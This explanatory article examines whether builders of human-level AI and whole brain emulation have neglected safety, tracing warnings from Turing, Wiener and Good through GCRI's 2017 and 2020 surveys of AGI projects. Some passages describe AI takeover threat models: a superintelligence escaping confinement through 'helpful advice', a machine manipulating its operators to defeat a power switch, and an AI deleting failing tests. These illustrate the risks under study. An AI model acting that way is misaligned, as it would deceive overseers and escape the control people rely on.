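# Neglect of ethics and safety among advocates of human-level AI and whole brain emulation

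## What are advocates of human-level AI and brain emulation accused of neglecting?

Critics accuse advocates of human-level AI and whole brain emulation of giving too little thought to what success could do to humanity. Human-level AI is artificial intelligence that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Some researchers hope to reach it by writing or training software, others by copying a human brain into a computer, which they call whole brain emulation. The accused include the staff of large AI companies, academics who build models of human cognition, and neuroscientists who want to run a brain as software.

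To judge the accusation, readers need to know which harm the critic has in mind and what the builder failed to do about it. For example, a laboratory may have a careful policy on the suffering of emulated mice but no position on human extinction. The terms also need care, because people in the field use several of them loosely and openly disagree about one.

### Human-level AI, AGI and superintelligence

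Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that can reason across a wide range of domains, and it is the usual name for the goal of projects that aim at human-level AI. *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) contrasts it with Deep Blue, the program that beat Garry Kasparov at chess and could do almost nothing else. Generality is separate from skill, however. Musser pointed out in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (September 2026) that pocket calculators are superhuman but narrow. The first large language models, which are programs that learn to predict the next word of a text, were general but barely articulate.

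The phrase "human-level" names no fixed standard, because people differ in ability, schooling and access to tools, as *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) addresses this problem by using the well-educated adult as its standard. It divides cognition into ten equally weighted abilities, including reasoning, working memory and visual processing, and tests AI systems on tasks adapted from psychological tests for people. OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 27% and its successor GPT-5 scored 57%. Neither earned any points for storing new long-term memories.

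Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) use a less demanding standard in *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*. According to Johnson's account of the article for the University of California, they reason that machines shouldn't have to know everything or solve every problem, because no individual person does. They conclude that current language models already have general intelligence. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, both said that AGI was here. Neither gave a definition or a test, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), and no generally accepted test exists. This disagreement matters for the charge of neglect because developers who put safety off until AGI is near need a definition under which it is still some way off, and under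 the looser definitions it is already here.

"Strong AI" is used loosely to mean human-level AI, but in philosophy it is the claim that a suitably programmed computer would have a mind. A program that converses flawlessly in Chinese and does everything else a person can do at a desk would be strong AI in the loose sense, but a philosopher could still ask whether it understands Chinese. Warnings about danger to humanity depend only on the loose sense, since a machine with no inner life could do all the damage that the critics fear.

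Superintelligence is an intellect that far exceeds human ability in nearly every domain. It could arise through an intelligence explosion, in which machines design better machines and machine intelligence grows rapidly. Hendrycks and colleagues call a system "recursive AI" if it could start such an explosion by carrying out the whole cycle of AI research and development without human input. If such a system took a year to design a successor that did this work twice as fast, the successor took six months to design the next, and so on, the total time would be less than two years however many generations there were. Real machines would run into limits, such as chip supply and the time experiments take, but the example shows why people who expect an explosion want safety work done beforehand.

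Alignment means making an AI system's goals and behavior match what people intend or value. If a programmer asks an AI to make software pass its tests, and the AI deletes the tests that fail, it is misaligned in a small way. Safety is the broader aim of preventing serious harm to humanity from AI or emulations. A system that carries out a dictator's wishes would be aligned with the dictator but unsafe for everyone else.

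### How an emulation differs from a trained AI

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes scanning a particular brain in detail and building a software model so faithful that it behaves in essentially the same way as the original. The running copy is called an emulation. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) explains that researchers would first record the brain's activity while the animal or person is alive. After death, they would fix the tissue chemically, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces the neurons from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes. Researchers turn the resulting wiring diagram into a mathematical model, adjust the model until it fits the recordings, and run it with a simulated or robotic body. So far they have complete wiring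 diagrams for a small worm and the fruit fly. The largest piece of human brain they have mapped in this detail is about one cubic millimetre.

On Sandberg and Bostrom's strict definition, an emulation must reproduce the brain's internal steps as well as its outputs. If *x*(*t*) is the state of the brain at time *t*, *I* its input and *O* its output, then *x*(*t*+1) = *f*(*I*, *x*(*t*)) and *O*(*t*) = *g*(*x*(*t*)). A model with rules *F* and *G* simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs for the same inputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same as *f*, apart from a relabelling of the states. Zanichelli and colleagues illustrate the difference with a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may copy the diarist's style very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation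 would find the memory or report that there was none.

To train an AI system, developers have a computer repeatedly adjust the numbers in a network until its outputs fit a huge body of text or other data. This process doesn't involve a brain. Neuromorphic AI lies somewhere between this approach and whole brain emulation, since it borrows the brain's working principles without copying any particular brain.

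Both brain emulation and AI training can leave builders with something they do not understand. Sandberg and Bostrom expect that emulating a brain would require detailed data, the local rules by which neurons change, and some understanding of how the brain works, but not a full account of how these produce intelligence. Speaking about language models, Leon Bergen, one of Chen's co-authors, told Johnson that "we do not understand why we were successful". Fitzgerald and colleagues count emulations as a kind of AGI because an emulation would be a computational system with general intelligence. But emulations and trained systems raise different worries, since an emulation begins as a copy of a person.

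### Who could come to harm

The gravest worries are that people will lose control of a powerful AI, that this will end in human extinction, or that a few people will use the technology to dominate the rest. Fitzgerald and colleagues summarise a model of the first two by Tony Barrett and Seth Baum, in which catastrophe requires six conditions: superintelligence is possible; someone builds the first AI that starts improving itself; containment fails, so the resulting superintelligence gains control of the planet; its makers fail to give it safe goals; it fails to arrive at safe goals by itself; and no human or machine can deter it. The chance of catastrophe is the product of the six probabilities, each conditional on the earlier ones being met, so halving any one and leaving the rest unchanged halves the total. People can influence four of the conditions, and a project that ignores all four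 neglects safety. They can decide whether to build the first AI, how to contain it, what goals to give it and how to deter it.

AGI could concentrate power even if humans never lose control of it, because the owner of an obedient AGI could use it to overpower rivals or a government. Brain emulation poses a similar risk. Software is easy to copy, so anyone who owned enough computers could run a hundred thousand copies of one loyal expert.

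Other harms would affect particular people without threatening humanity's survival. With present methods, someone who agrees to a brain scan must agree to the destruction of their brain. They must also consider that others may run the copy, duplicate it, set it to work, or switch it off. Hendrycks and colleagues define "replacement AI" as AI that does almost all tasks better and more cheaply than people, which would leave human labour with no economic value. Sandberg and Bostrom mention back-up copies of people and "digital immortality" as possible uses of emulation, provided that it is affordable. If only the rich could afford it, everyone else would be denied these ways of avoiding death.

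Advocates are also accused of neglecting possible harm to the software itself. A being that matters morally for its own sake, such as a dog but not a pocket calculator, has moral status and can be wronged. The philosophical sense of strong AI is relevant here because a program with no mind could hardly suffer. *Can software suffer?* (2014), a news article about a paper by Sandberg, raises the problem for emulations of both animals and humans. Gizmodo reported Sandberg's proposal to give virtual mice virtual painkillers, and his warning that researchers would have to consider whether switching off a conscious program harms it.

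Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment Versus AI Ethical Treatment*, hold that AI development should avoid both creating unaligned systems that threaten humanity and mistreating systems that merit moral consideration. Confining a powerful AI, testing it under false pretences and retraining it when it misbehaves may protect people, but may also wrong the AI if it has moral status. Showing that a project is careless about AI welfare therefore doesn't show whether it neglects the risk of human extinction, or vice versa.

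### Five kinds of neglect

The most obvious kind of neglect is never mentioning a danger. To show it, a critic has to search a project's papers, website, talks and interviews and find nothing about that danger. Even a thorough search covers only what is public. Companies keep much of their work private, a small team may publish nothing at all, and someone who studies how a system could be misused has good reason to withhold the details. Fitzgerald and colleagues, whose survey used only open sources, had the same problem with profit. Most corporate projects did not name it as a goal, but they suspect that many pursue it anyway. It would be odd to treat silence about safety as stronger evidence than silence about profit. Internal documents, budgets or staff testimony could settle whether a project neglects a danger it never mentions publicly.

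Postponement means leaving a danger for later. A dated statement is enough to show that it happened. For example, the workshop behind Sandberg and Bostrom's roadmap left ethics to future meetings in the hope of understanding the brain better first. To show that this was neglect, a critic also needs to know what the same people did afterwards and whether the knowledge they were waiting for was likely to arrive before the danger. An omission from a single document is weaker evidence of neglect. Zanichelli and colleagues state that their technical report does not examine ethics, but they are free to do so elsewhere.

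Some builders dismiss the danger. Fitzgerald and colleagues find two forms of this dismissal in the literature, one that AGI will never outsmart humanity and the other that the risk is too unlikely or too distant to merit attention. Dismissal is easy to document because people who dismiss the danger usually do so in print. But someone who has examined a danger and concluded that it isn't real has not neglected it. The accusation of neglect holds only if their reasons are bad or their confidence goes well beyond what those reasons support, and deciding that requires arguing about the danger itself.

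In acknowledgement without work, the builders agree that the danger is real but do nothing about it. Their agreement is usually public, but a lack of safety staff, money, experiments or design changes is much harder to establish, for the same reasons that silence is hard to interpret. On Fitzgerald and colleagues' scale of engagement on safety, such a project counts as "moderate". A project with dedicated safety efforts is "active", one that argues against the concerns is "dismissive", and one with too little information in the sources to judge is "unspecified". The scale has no category for a project whose safety work is real but too small for the stakes. A project that does its own safety work while ridiculing other people's worries still counts as active.

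Doing too little safety work is the hardest kind of neglect to prove, because the critic needs to know both how much a project does and how much it should do. Suppose a company has one safety researcher among fifty staff. If its AGI has a 1% chance of killing all eight billion people alive, the expected toll is 80 million deaths, and one researcher seems far too few. If the chance is one in a billion, the expected toll is eight deaths, and one researcher may be plenty. Honest people who estimate the risk differently can therefore disagree about whether the company neglects safety. They may also disagree about whether more researchers would help, since some problems can't be solved by adding people.

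A company's critics and defenders can both be right, because it can be guilty of some of these kinds of neglect and not others. Wren Systems, an imaginary company with forty staff, plans to emulate a mouse brain and use what it learns to build AGI. Its website warns that AGI could escape human control, but nobody at the company works on preventing that. Two of its engineers have written software that pauses the emulated mouse when it shows signs of distress. Its plan for scanning human volunteers leaves the rules on consent to "a later phase". Wren acknowledges the risk of losing control but does no work on it, and it has postponed the question of consent. However, it mentions both issues and dismisses neither, and its care for the mouse may be exemplary.

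### The charge and the answer

Critics argue that AGI or emulation could do harm on a scale that few other technologies could match, and that some of the harm would be permanent. Builders create this risk, know their systems best, and can change the design, which bystanders cannot. Yet critics say builders spend nearly all their effort on making the technology work. Fitzgerald and colleagues say that researchers who pursue AGI for the sake of knowledge are more likely to regard building it as a worthy goal in itself and to pay little attention to its dangers. They add that most discussions of AGI either support building it or never seriously consider whether to, because the participants presume that somebody will build it anyway. Good intentions do not answer the critics' charge, because caring about humanity does not reduce the danger if a developer does no safety work.

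Advocates reply that many of them have publicly taken the danger seriously. *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety* (Wiley, 2019) records that the Carboncopies Foundation, which promotes brain emulation, devoted a workshop to AI safety in March 2019. Others think the danger is real but manageable. Fitzgerald and colleagues count Ben Goertzel, a longtime AGI developer, among those who argue that people can train an AGI to have safe goals and that the process is not exceptionally fragile, so projects should attend to safety without making an unusual effort. Some add that nobody can design good safeguards for a machine before knowing how it will work. Delay would also have drawbacks, because AGI could help with problems that people have failed to solve, and emulations could speed up the search for treatments for brain disease. If catastrophe is unlikely and safety is fairly easy to achieve, then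 modest attention is enough and much of what looks like neglect is a sensible use of time, but many critics reject both assumptions.

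## Did the early advocates discuss the danger?

Many early advocates discussed the danger. Several who first argued that machines could match human intelligence also wrote that such machines might take control or exterminate humanity. Few proposed any work to prevent this, and even fewer did any.

lukeprog (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, compiled a timeline of arguments about AI catastrophe up to 1993. The name is the username of Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a research group concerned with AI risk. His timeline begins with the novelist Samuel Butler, who in 1863 called for "war to the death" against machines before they could replace us. It is good evidence that people knew of the danger. It can't show how many builders never mentioned it, however, because lukeprog was looking for people who had spoken up.

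### Turing, Wiener and Samuel

The British mathematician Alan Turing treated the subject lightly at first. In his 1950 paper on whether machines can think, he considered the objection that the consequences would be too dreadful, and replied that people who felt this way needed consolation more than refutation. In 1951 he was blunter, remarking that "we should have to expect the machines to take control" (quoted in Eden, Moor and colleagues, *Singularity Hypotheses*, 2012). In a BBC talk that year, he mentioned turning off the power at strategic moments as a way to keep machines subservient. Turing's talks were full of irony, and readers still disagree about how seriously he meant this. If he meant it, he acknowledged the danger without working on it, though in 1951 nobody had a machine to test a safeguard on.

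Nine years later Norbert Wiener explained why a power switch might not be enough. Wiener was a mathematician at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and the founder of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, published in the journal *Science*, Wiener (1960) argued that a machine can be dangerous just by being faster than its makers, even if it is no more intelligent. People may take so long to understand what a fast machine is doing that their criticism is "ineffective until long after it is relevant", and so they may not know when to switch it off. He compared them to a patient with ataxia, who has healthy muscles but cannot stand because no information comes back about the position of the limbs.

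Machines that learn make this problem worse. Wiener's example was a checkers program at IBM. A simple checkers program gives numerical weights to factors such as pieces gained and mobility, and chooses the move with the highest score. A learning program also periodically uses the record of past games to calculate which weights would have best fitted the wins. After 10 to 20 hours of this, the IBM program could beat the person who had programmed it. Wiener thought that by then the designer of such a machine no longer understands many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions.

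Wiener then considered what would happen if a machine like this had the wrong goal. A bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity could bankrupt its owner with unsaleable bottles before he learned that he should have stopped it six months earlier. A machine that learned from war games when to launch missiles might win on points and destroy the country, if the rules for victory differed from what the country wanted. Wiener therefore argued that people need to make certain that "the purpose put into the machine" is one they actually want. He asked scientists to keep re-examining whether their work served human ends, and to imagine where its full use might lead. He did not explain how anyone could check a machine's purpose. The charge of neglect hardly applies to Wiener, who was warning about automation rather than trying to build human-level AI, but his article matters because it put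 the argument in front of the people who were trying to build it.

One of them, Arthur Samuel, replied in *Science* four months later. He had written the IBM checkers program, so he was the programmer who, according to Wiener, had lost full control of his machine. In the extracts in Today in Science History's *Arthur L. Samuel Quotes*, Samuel insists that a machine "is not a genie", has no will, and produces nothing that people have not put in. He says its apparent intentions are the programmer's, or "subsidiary intentions derived from these" by rules that the programmer specified.

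But the danger comes from the subsidiary intentions. If an owner tells a machine to make as many bottles as possible, the machine may derive the subsidiary aim of spending all the firm's money on glass. Every step follows from the owner's instruction, as Samuel says, but the owner still goes bankrupt. Samuel had a stronger case when he denied that the program had a will, since Wiener had compared intelligent machines to clever slaves who come to dominate their masters. Samuel's reply is a clear case of dismissal and, at least on these extracts, a fair case of neglect, because it misses Wiener's main argument.

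Samuel (1962) wrote in *Artificial Intelligence* that AI is "neither a myth nor a threat to man". About twenty years later, in *The Future of Automatic Machinery*, he was still complaining of Wiener's "obsession with the dangers of automation".

By then the worry had spread well beyond scientific journals. *Will the computer outwit man?* (Burck, 1964), a feature in the business magazine *Fortune*, began with humanity's ancient fear that its own devices might destroy it. Not all the builders of the time could excuse themselves by saying that human-level AI was far off. Open Philanthropy (2016) quotes a 1957 talk by Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, who expected machines to handle the same range of problems as the human mind "in a visible future", though he gave no date.

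### I. J. Good's warnings

I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, was enthusiastic about superintelligence and wrote repeatedly about its dangers. In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) described how a machine that could design a better machine would set off an "explosion", after which people would no longer need to work. The result could be a utopia or "the extermination of the human race". The key was to give the machines "the aim of serving human beings", a problem now called alignment, which became a research field only decades later.

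People might give machines this aim by training them. Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested that training a brain-like machine would resemble training a baby, with demonstrations and positive and negative reinforcement. To the objection that machines can't have proper motives because they feel no pleasure or pain, he replied that a homing missile behaves as if it had motives, and that machines might feel pleasure and pain after all. The missile is an uncomfortable example, because it will pursue whatever target someone gives it. Good also saw that a selfish machine might refuse to design a better replacement, but he treated this as an obstacle to progress and proposed letting the machine enlarge itself instead.

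His main safeguard in 1962 was political. He wanted there to be, eventually, a single machine under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict. He supposed that if America and Russia built the first two, the machines would hold a summit conference and decide to join together. He guessed that all this would happen in 1978. Since he expected superintelligence in sixteen years, we might expect him to have said more about how to control it.

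*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) begins, "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine." Good wrote that such a machine, his term for a superintelligence, would be the last invention people ever had to make, but only if it was "docile enough" to explain how they could control it. Barrat points out in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent* that people who quote the passage often leave out this condition. Good complained that hardly anyone made the point outside science fiction.

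Good's condition requires people to learn from the machine how to control it, so the machine must already be trustworthy when they ask. A docile first machine might give excellent advice about controlling its successors, but if it lied, nobody would be clever enough to notice. Control therefore depends on the first machine's motives. Yet the research in Good's paper concerned how to build such a machine. He developed a theory of how groups of brain cells produce thought, because he believed that designers would need to understand the brain better.

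Good (1970) came closer to proposing safety work. In *Some future social repercussions of computers*, he suggested that someone start an association to deal with the dangers, and he hoped that people would have thoroughly discussed the safeguards by 1980. He had also come to see how a machine might defeat Turing's power switch. In a passage that lukeprog quotes, the machine recommends its own operators, sees that they are well paid, picks older men who aren't worried about losing their jobs, and later replaces them with robots. Good concluded that people must watch the machine's motivation, as they should with politicians.

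AI researchers held some discussions of their responsibilities in these years. In the early 1970s Donald Michie, a leading British researcher, took part in the Serbelloni group's discussions of the social implications of machine intelligence. According to *Artificial intelligentsia and its discontents*, he did not get all he wanted from them and turned increasingly to historians and politicians for advice. But at least two decades passed before anyone founded an association of the kind Good wanted. The Extropy Institute, whose members discussed such questions, dates from 1991. The Singularity Institute followed in 2000, and it took up safety only after its co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky changed his mind about hurrying to build superintelligence.

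By 1982 Good was considering a different approach. Philosophers had failed to settle the basic questions of ethics in 2,500 years, so perhaps people should build an ultraintelligent machine first and ask it for the answers. lukeprog quotes him as saying only that nobody could rule this out. Even so, this approach would postpone the ethical problem until the machine was already powerful enough to do harm.

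Barrat reports that Good later changed his mind about whether the machine would save humanity. When the IEEE Computer Society gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award in 1998, he wrote a biographical note in the third person for the ceremony, but nobody read it aloud. In the note he recalled the opening sentence of the 1965 paper and wrote that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He compared people to lemmings and thought international competition would make it impossible to prevent the machines from taking over.

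Barrat is the only source for Good's change of mind, but his evidence is fairly good. Leslie Pendleton, Good's assistant for many years, remembered the change before she found the note, and the note is in Good's own words. It expresses a suspicion rather than a firm belief. Good had already written about extermination in 1959, so what changed in old age was his estimate of the likely outcome, not his awareness of the danger. Of the five kinds of neglect, acknowledgement without work fits him best, with some postponement in 1982.

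### Moravec, Vinge, Joy and Kurzweil

The roboticist Hans Moravec accepted the danger and wanted to press on anyway. In passages from his 1988 book *Mind Children* that lukeprog quotes, he wrote that intelligent machines "threaten our existence" and asked why anyone should rush to build them. He answered that the universe will sooner or later produce a deadly virus, an asteroid strike or something worse, and that a bigger and more capable culture can better deal with such things. He thought that a culture that grows fast enough has some chance of surviving forever.

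The mathematics is sound. If the chance of destruction in century *n* is *p*ₙ, the chance of surviving forever is the product of all the terms (1 − *p*ₙ). If the risk stays at 1% per century, the chance of surviving a thousand centuries is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000, and the chance of surviving forever is zero. If growth instead halves the risk every century, starting from 1%, the chance of surviving forever is about 98%.

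But this does not show that people should rush. Suppose that the other risks shrink because of AI, that building it now has a 10% chance of destroying humanity, and that a century of safety work would lower this to 5%. Building it now gives a chance of survival of 0.90 × 0.98, or about 88%. Waiting adds a century at 1% risk but gives 0.99 × 0.95 × 0.98, or about 92%. With these invented figures, waiting is better as long as it lowers the risk from AI by more than about one percentage point. Moravec also wrote of the survival of "our culture", which machines might carry on without any people, so his argument has a large gap for readers who care about the people. In these passages he offered only faster growth as a remedy, so he too acknowledged the danger without offering any work to reduce it. Hugo de Garis similarly tried to build artificial brains while predicting a terrible war over them.

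Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, disputed that people could simply lock a superintelligence up. His 1993 essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* asked readers to imagine being shut in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than they do. A year of the prisoner's thinking would take about half a minute of the masters' time. Within a few such years, Vinge wrote, the prisoner could surely come up with "helpful advice" that happened to lead to freedom. He thought it safer to use computers to amplify the intelligence of the people who work with them, and he suggested research projects of this kind, though they offer little to someone determined to build an independent AI. He also predicted that critics of machine intelligence would get good press until computers had hardware as powerful as a human brain.

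Bill Joy, co-founder of Sun Microsystems, went further in a 2000 article, warning, as Eden and colleagues put it, that the most powerful technologies of the new century threatened to make humans an endangered species. He meant robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology (engineering at the scale of molecules). His remedy was relinquishment, an agreement not to develop the most dangerous technologies or pursue some of the knowledge behind them. Joy can't fairly be accused of any of the five kinds of neglect. However, his proposal depended on builders agreeing to stop, and it offered no help to those who carried on.

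The inventor Ray Kurzweil answered Joy in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), a book famous for its optimism that also has a long chapter on dangers. Kurzweil rejected a general halt but accepted narrower limits, and he called for much more spending on defences against threats such as engineered viruses. He had less to offer on superintelligent AI, conceding that nothing could give absolute protection against it. He trusted an open market, where each small step has to win customers' acceptance and so tends to reflect human values.

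A market may well discourage products that harm their buyers, but it is much less likely to stop a product that serves its buyer while endangering everybody else. Customers can also object only after they have seen what a product does, and Wiener had explained in 1960 why that may be too late. Kurzweil discussed the danger and proposed work, mostly on other technologies, so the fairest criticism of him is that he proposed too little for AI.

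### The AAAI panel

In 2008 the president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a leading society in the field, set up a panel of prominent researchers to consider the long-term future of AI. The panel talked by email and telephone for several months and met in February 2009 at Asilomar in California. The place was partly symbolic, because molecular biologists had met there in 1975 to agree on how to handle new techniques for altering DNA. Eden and colleagues reprint the interim report by the panel's chairs, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft and Bart Selman of Cornell University, with replies from Vinge and the AI researcher Itamar Arel.

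The panel was sceptical about an intelligence explosion and about "large-scale loss of control of intelligent systems". It wanted researchers to tell the public that such radical outcomes were unlikely, explain why scientists felt comfortable, and direct attention to nearer problems, some of them serious. One subgroup worried that criminals or hostile governments might use AI to study people in depth and attack them, and recommended work on defences in advance. It also wanted machines that could explain their reasoning and hand control back to people smoothly. Another subgroup discussed who should be liable when an autonomous system does costly damage, and what it means for a machine to display feelings that it doesn't have.

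Horvitz and Selman gave little argument for the panel's scepticism about loss of control. The closest they came was to contrast AI researchers with the biologists of 1975, who faced sudden advances and had recently paused some of their research. AI, by comparison, had made "relatively graceful, ongoing progress", which its own researchers found somewhat disappointing. But slow progress so far is weak evidence about a danger that would follow from faster progress. Despite its scepticism, the panel asked for some of the work that people who feared loss of control would have wanted. It recommended more research on how to understand and verify the range of behaviours of complex systems, and some members wanted technical work on the likelihood and risks of an intelligence explosion.

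Arel thought the report reflected the field's "disappointment and frustration" at the lack of a breakthrough, and warned that one might come soon. He thought researchers should assume that human-level AI was possible and ask how much time people would have before they could no longer control it. In his view, simply dismissing such scenarios might prove "a historical mistake of epic proportions". He named deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, among the promising lines of research. The slow progress that had reassured the panel later sped up, and deep learning became the basis of the large language models that some people now describe as AGI.

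Vinge's reply was surprisingly mild for someone who had argued that nobody could confine a superintelligence. He agreed with the panel that better collaboration between people and machines was valuable, and called this and continued discussion the most important measures for a good outcome. He wrote that no one needed to "cry in the wilderness", because more and more people would become involved over time, "mostly for happy reasons". He may have been right that more people would become involved, but people who join a field for happy reasons won't necessarily work on its dangers.

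### Ignorance or failure to act?

These authors knew about the danger. Even Samuel and the AAAI panel considered the warnings before rejecting them. Some of the many researchers who wrote nothing on the subject may never have thought about it, but by the mid-1960s they could have read about it in *Science* or *Fortune*.

A better defence is that the early advocates could not have done useful work on the danger. *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, a history of research on AI and human survival, describes the twentieth-century arguments as speculative and says that later mathematical and technical breakthroughs made it possible to state them rigorously. This excuses Turing almost completely, since nobody in 1951 could have run the experiments that alignment researchers run on language models today.

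This excuse becomes weaker for the others as the decades pass. Setting up Good's association required only a few letters and a meeting room. Once Samuel's program could beat him, he or a colleague could have studied how well its programmers understood its choices and how often a high score went with play they hadn't intended. This work wouldn't have solved the problem of controlling a superintelligence, but it would have been a start on the questions Wiener raised. By 2009 the panel could name research worth doing on the behaviour of complex systems. The early advocates' main fault was therefore that they failed to work on a danger that several of them had described very clearly.

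## How much safety work do AGI projects do?

The early advocates were few enough to judge individually, but by the 2010s dozens of groups were trying to build AGI, so anyone who accused them of neglecting safety needed a count. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation, made the first one. His *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum 2017) identified 45 projects. A second survey, by Fitzgerald, Baum and colleagues (2020), found 72. Both surveys are now historical records of what builders told the public about safety shortly before large language models changed the field.

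### How GCRI found and coded the projects

Baum looked for projects in eight years of the *Journal of Artificial General Intelligence*, seven years of AGI conference proceedings, 11 technical surveys and two online lists, according to GCRI's summary of the survey. He also searched Google and Google Scholar and added projects he already knew about. For the second survey, in 2020, Fitzgerald and colleagues also searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and took suggestions from readers of the first. These three sources supplied 26 of the 39 projects that were new to the survey. Nearly all of the apparent growth in the number of projects came from the wider search, since at least 70 projects had already been active in 2017.

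To count as active in 2020, a project had to be working towards AGI and to have published an update since 2018, even if only a blog post. The survey therefore counted Uber AI Labs, which Uber had already closed, and Astrum, a Canadian company that may have had no full-time staff left after its founder took another job. The survey also listed 39 groups that advertised an interest in AGI but showed little sign of working on it, and left them out of the count.

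Fitzgerald and colleagues then coded each project's engagement on safety as active, moderate, dismissive or unspecified. They relied on websites, papers, press articles and published interviews, mostly in English. They cited their evidence for each code, so readers can check how much safety work a project needed to count as active.

Projects did not have to do much to earn the code. Cognitive Science & Solutions, a small American company, earned it by describing its AI as trustworthy, explainable, reliable and repeatable. Cyc, which has been assembling common-sense knowledge since 1984, earned it because a partner company's website said that human experts could easily review the system's reasoning. Susaro, a tiny company in New York, was coded active because it promised an unprecedented degree of safety, although its leader had also dismissed the AGI doomsday scenarios as "logically incoherent".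 Charles Simon, who built a program called Brain Simulator II, wrote a book chapter on the threats from AGI, but his project was coded only moderate. DeepMind and OpenAI were also coded active, on much better evidence, since they were doing joint research on long-term safety.

### What silence means

In 2020, 18 projects were active on safety, 12 were moderate and 4 were dismissive. The other 38 had published too little for Fitzgerald and colleagues to judge. The active projects made up 25% of all 72 projects, but 53% of the 34 they could code. Critics can therefore correctly say that three-quarters of AGI projects had no visible safety programme, while defenders can correctly say that most projects with a known position were working on safety.

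They disagree about the 38 silent projects. If a fraction *s* of these did safety work without mentioning it, and the other projects were coded correctly, the true share of active projects was (18 + 38*s*)/72. That is 25% if none of the silent projects did safety work, 53% if they did it at the same rate as the other 34, and 78% if they all did.

The defender's 53% is probably too high. A project with a safety team has good reasons to mention it, because that reassures investors, recruits and the public, so the silent projects probably did less safety work than the others. Active projects would be a majority of the 72 only if more than 47% of the silent ones did safety work without disclosing it. Half of the silent projects had about five staff or fewer, and probably few of these small teams did undisclosed safety work.

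A project's silence on safety is a much worse guide to what its members thought. Eric Horvitz, who had co-chaired the AAAI panel on the long-term future of AI, led Microsoft Research AI in 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed that project as unspecified because the safety work they found there concerned aircraft. Ben Goertzel led both OpenCog, which they classed as active, and SingularityNET, which they classed as unspecified. He presumably held the same views about AGI at both.

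The surveys show no sign that AGI projects became more or less careful between 2017 and 2020. Fitzgerald and colleagues recoded Baum's 45 projects by their own rules and counted 13 as active (29%). Of the 70 projects they now knew had existed in 2017, 16 were active (23%). The 2020 share, 25%, lies between these two figures.

### Were universities worse than companies?

Fitzgerald and colleagues were particularly critical of academic projects, which they said had done relatively little about safety. In their totals, 19 of the 42 purely corporate projects were active or moderate on safety (45%), compared with 5 of the 13 purely academic ones (38%). This gap is so small that if one more of the academic projects had been active or moderate, the academic share would have been higher than the corporate one.

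If we set aside the moderate projects, the survey's entries for individual projects show that 4 of the 13 academic projects were active (31%), compared with 9 of the 42 corporate ones (21%). All four dismissive projects belonged to companies. One was Numenta, whose founder Jeff Hawkins saw no threat to humanity from machine intelligence. These numbers are too small to conclude that academics were more careful, but they don't show that academics were less careful. Companies more often acknowledged the danger without working on it.

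Goals made a bigger difference. Of the 20 projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity, 11 (55%) were active or moderate on safety, compared with 4 of the 11 (36%) whose only stated goal was to advance knowledge. This fits the suspicion that people who build AGI out of curiosity think less about its consequences. But Fitzgerald and colleagues took both the goals and the safety codes from what projects published. A company's web page about how AGI will cure diseases is a more obvious place to mention the risks than a laboratory's page about its theory of human memory. The difference may therefore partly reflect how much each project wrote about society.

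### What happens if larger projects count for more

A count of projects gives DeepMind the same weight as NDEYSS, a GitHub page whose creator hoped to upload human minds into computers. Of the 72 projects, 30 had about five full-time staff or fewer, and some appeared to be one person's hobby. The largest had more than 100 full-time staff. The table separates the 19 medium-sized or larger projects (roughly 15 staff or more) from the 53 smaller ones.

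| Engagement on safety | All 72 projects | 53 smaller projects | 19 larger projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 18 | 11 | 7 |
| Moderate | 12 | 10 | 2 |
| Dismissive | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| Unspecified | 38 | 29 | 9 |

Larger projects were more likely to be active, at 37% compared with 21%. But Fitzgerald and colleagues coded nearly half of them as unspecified too. Of the four largest, DeepMind and OpenAI were active. The unspecified two were Blue Brain, a Swiss project to simulate the mouse brain, and the Human Brain Project, a European consortium with a billion dollars to spend over ten years. The code covers only AGI safety, not how the brain projects handled other ethical questions.

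Weighting projects by size raises the share that is active on safety. As rough guesses based on the survey's size ranges, we can assume that a small project has 3 staff, a small-to-medium one 10, a medium one 22, a medium-to-large one 40 and a large one 100. Active projects, which are 25% of all projects, would then employ about 38% of all AGI developers, and silent projects about 49%. Leaving out Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project raises the active share of developers to 46% and lowers the silent share to 37%. So the critic's case is weaker for the big AI developers than for AGI projects in general, and the two brain projects account for a good deal of the silent share.

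However, this calculation counts every engineer at an active project, including those who never think about safety. A company with one safety researcher and 99 people making its AI more capable would add 100 people to the active side. Weighting by size can show how many developers worked at projects with a safety effort, but not how large that effort was.

### Did the survey find "widespread neglect"?

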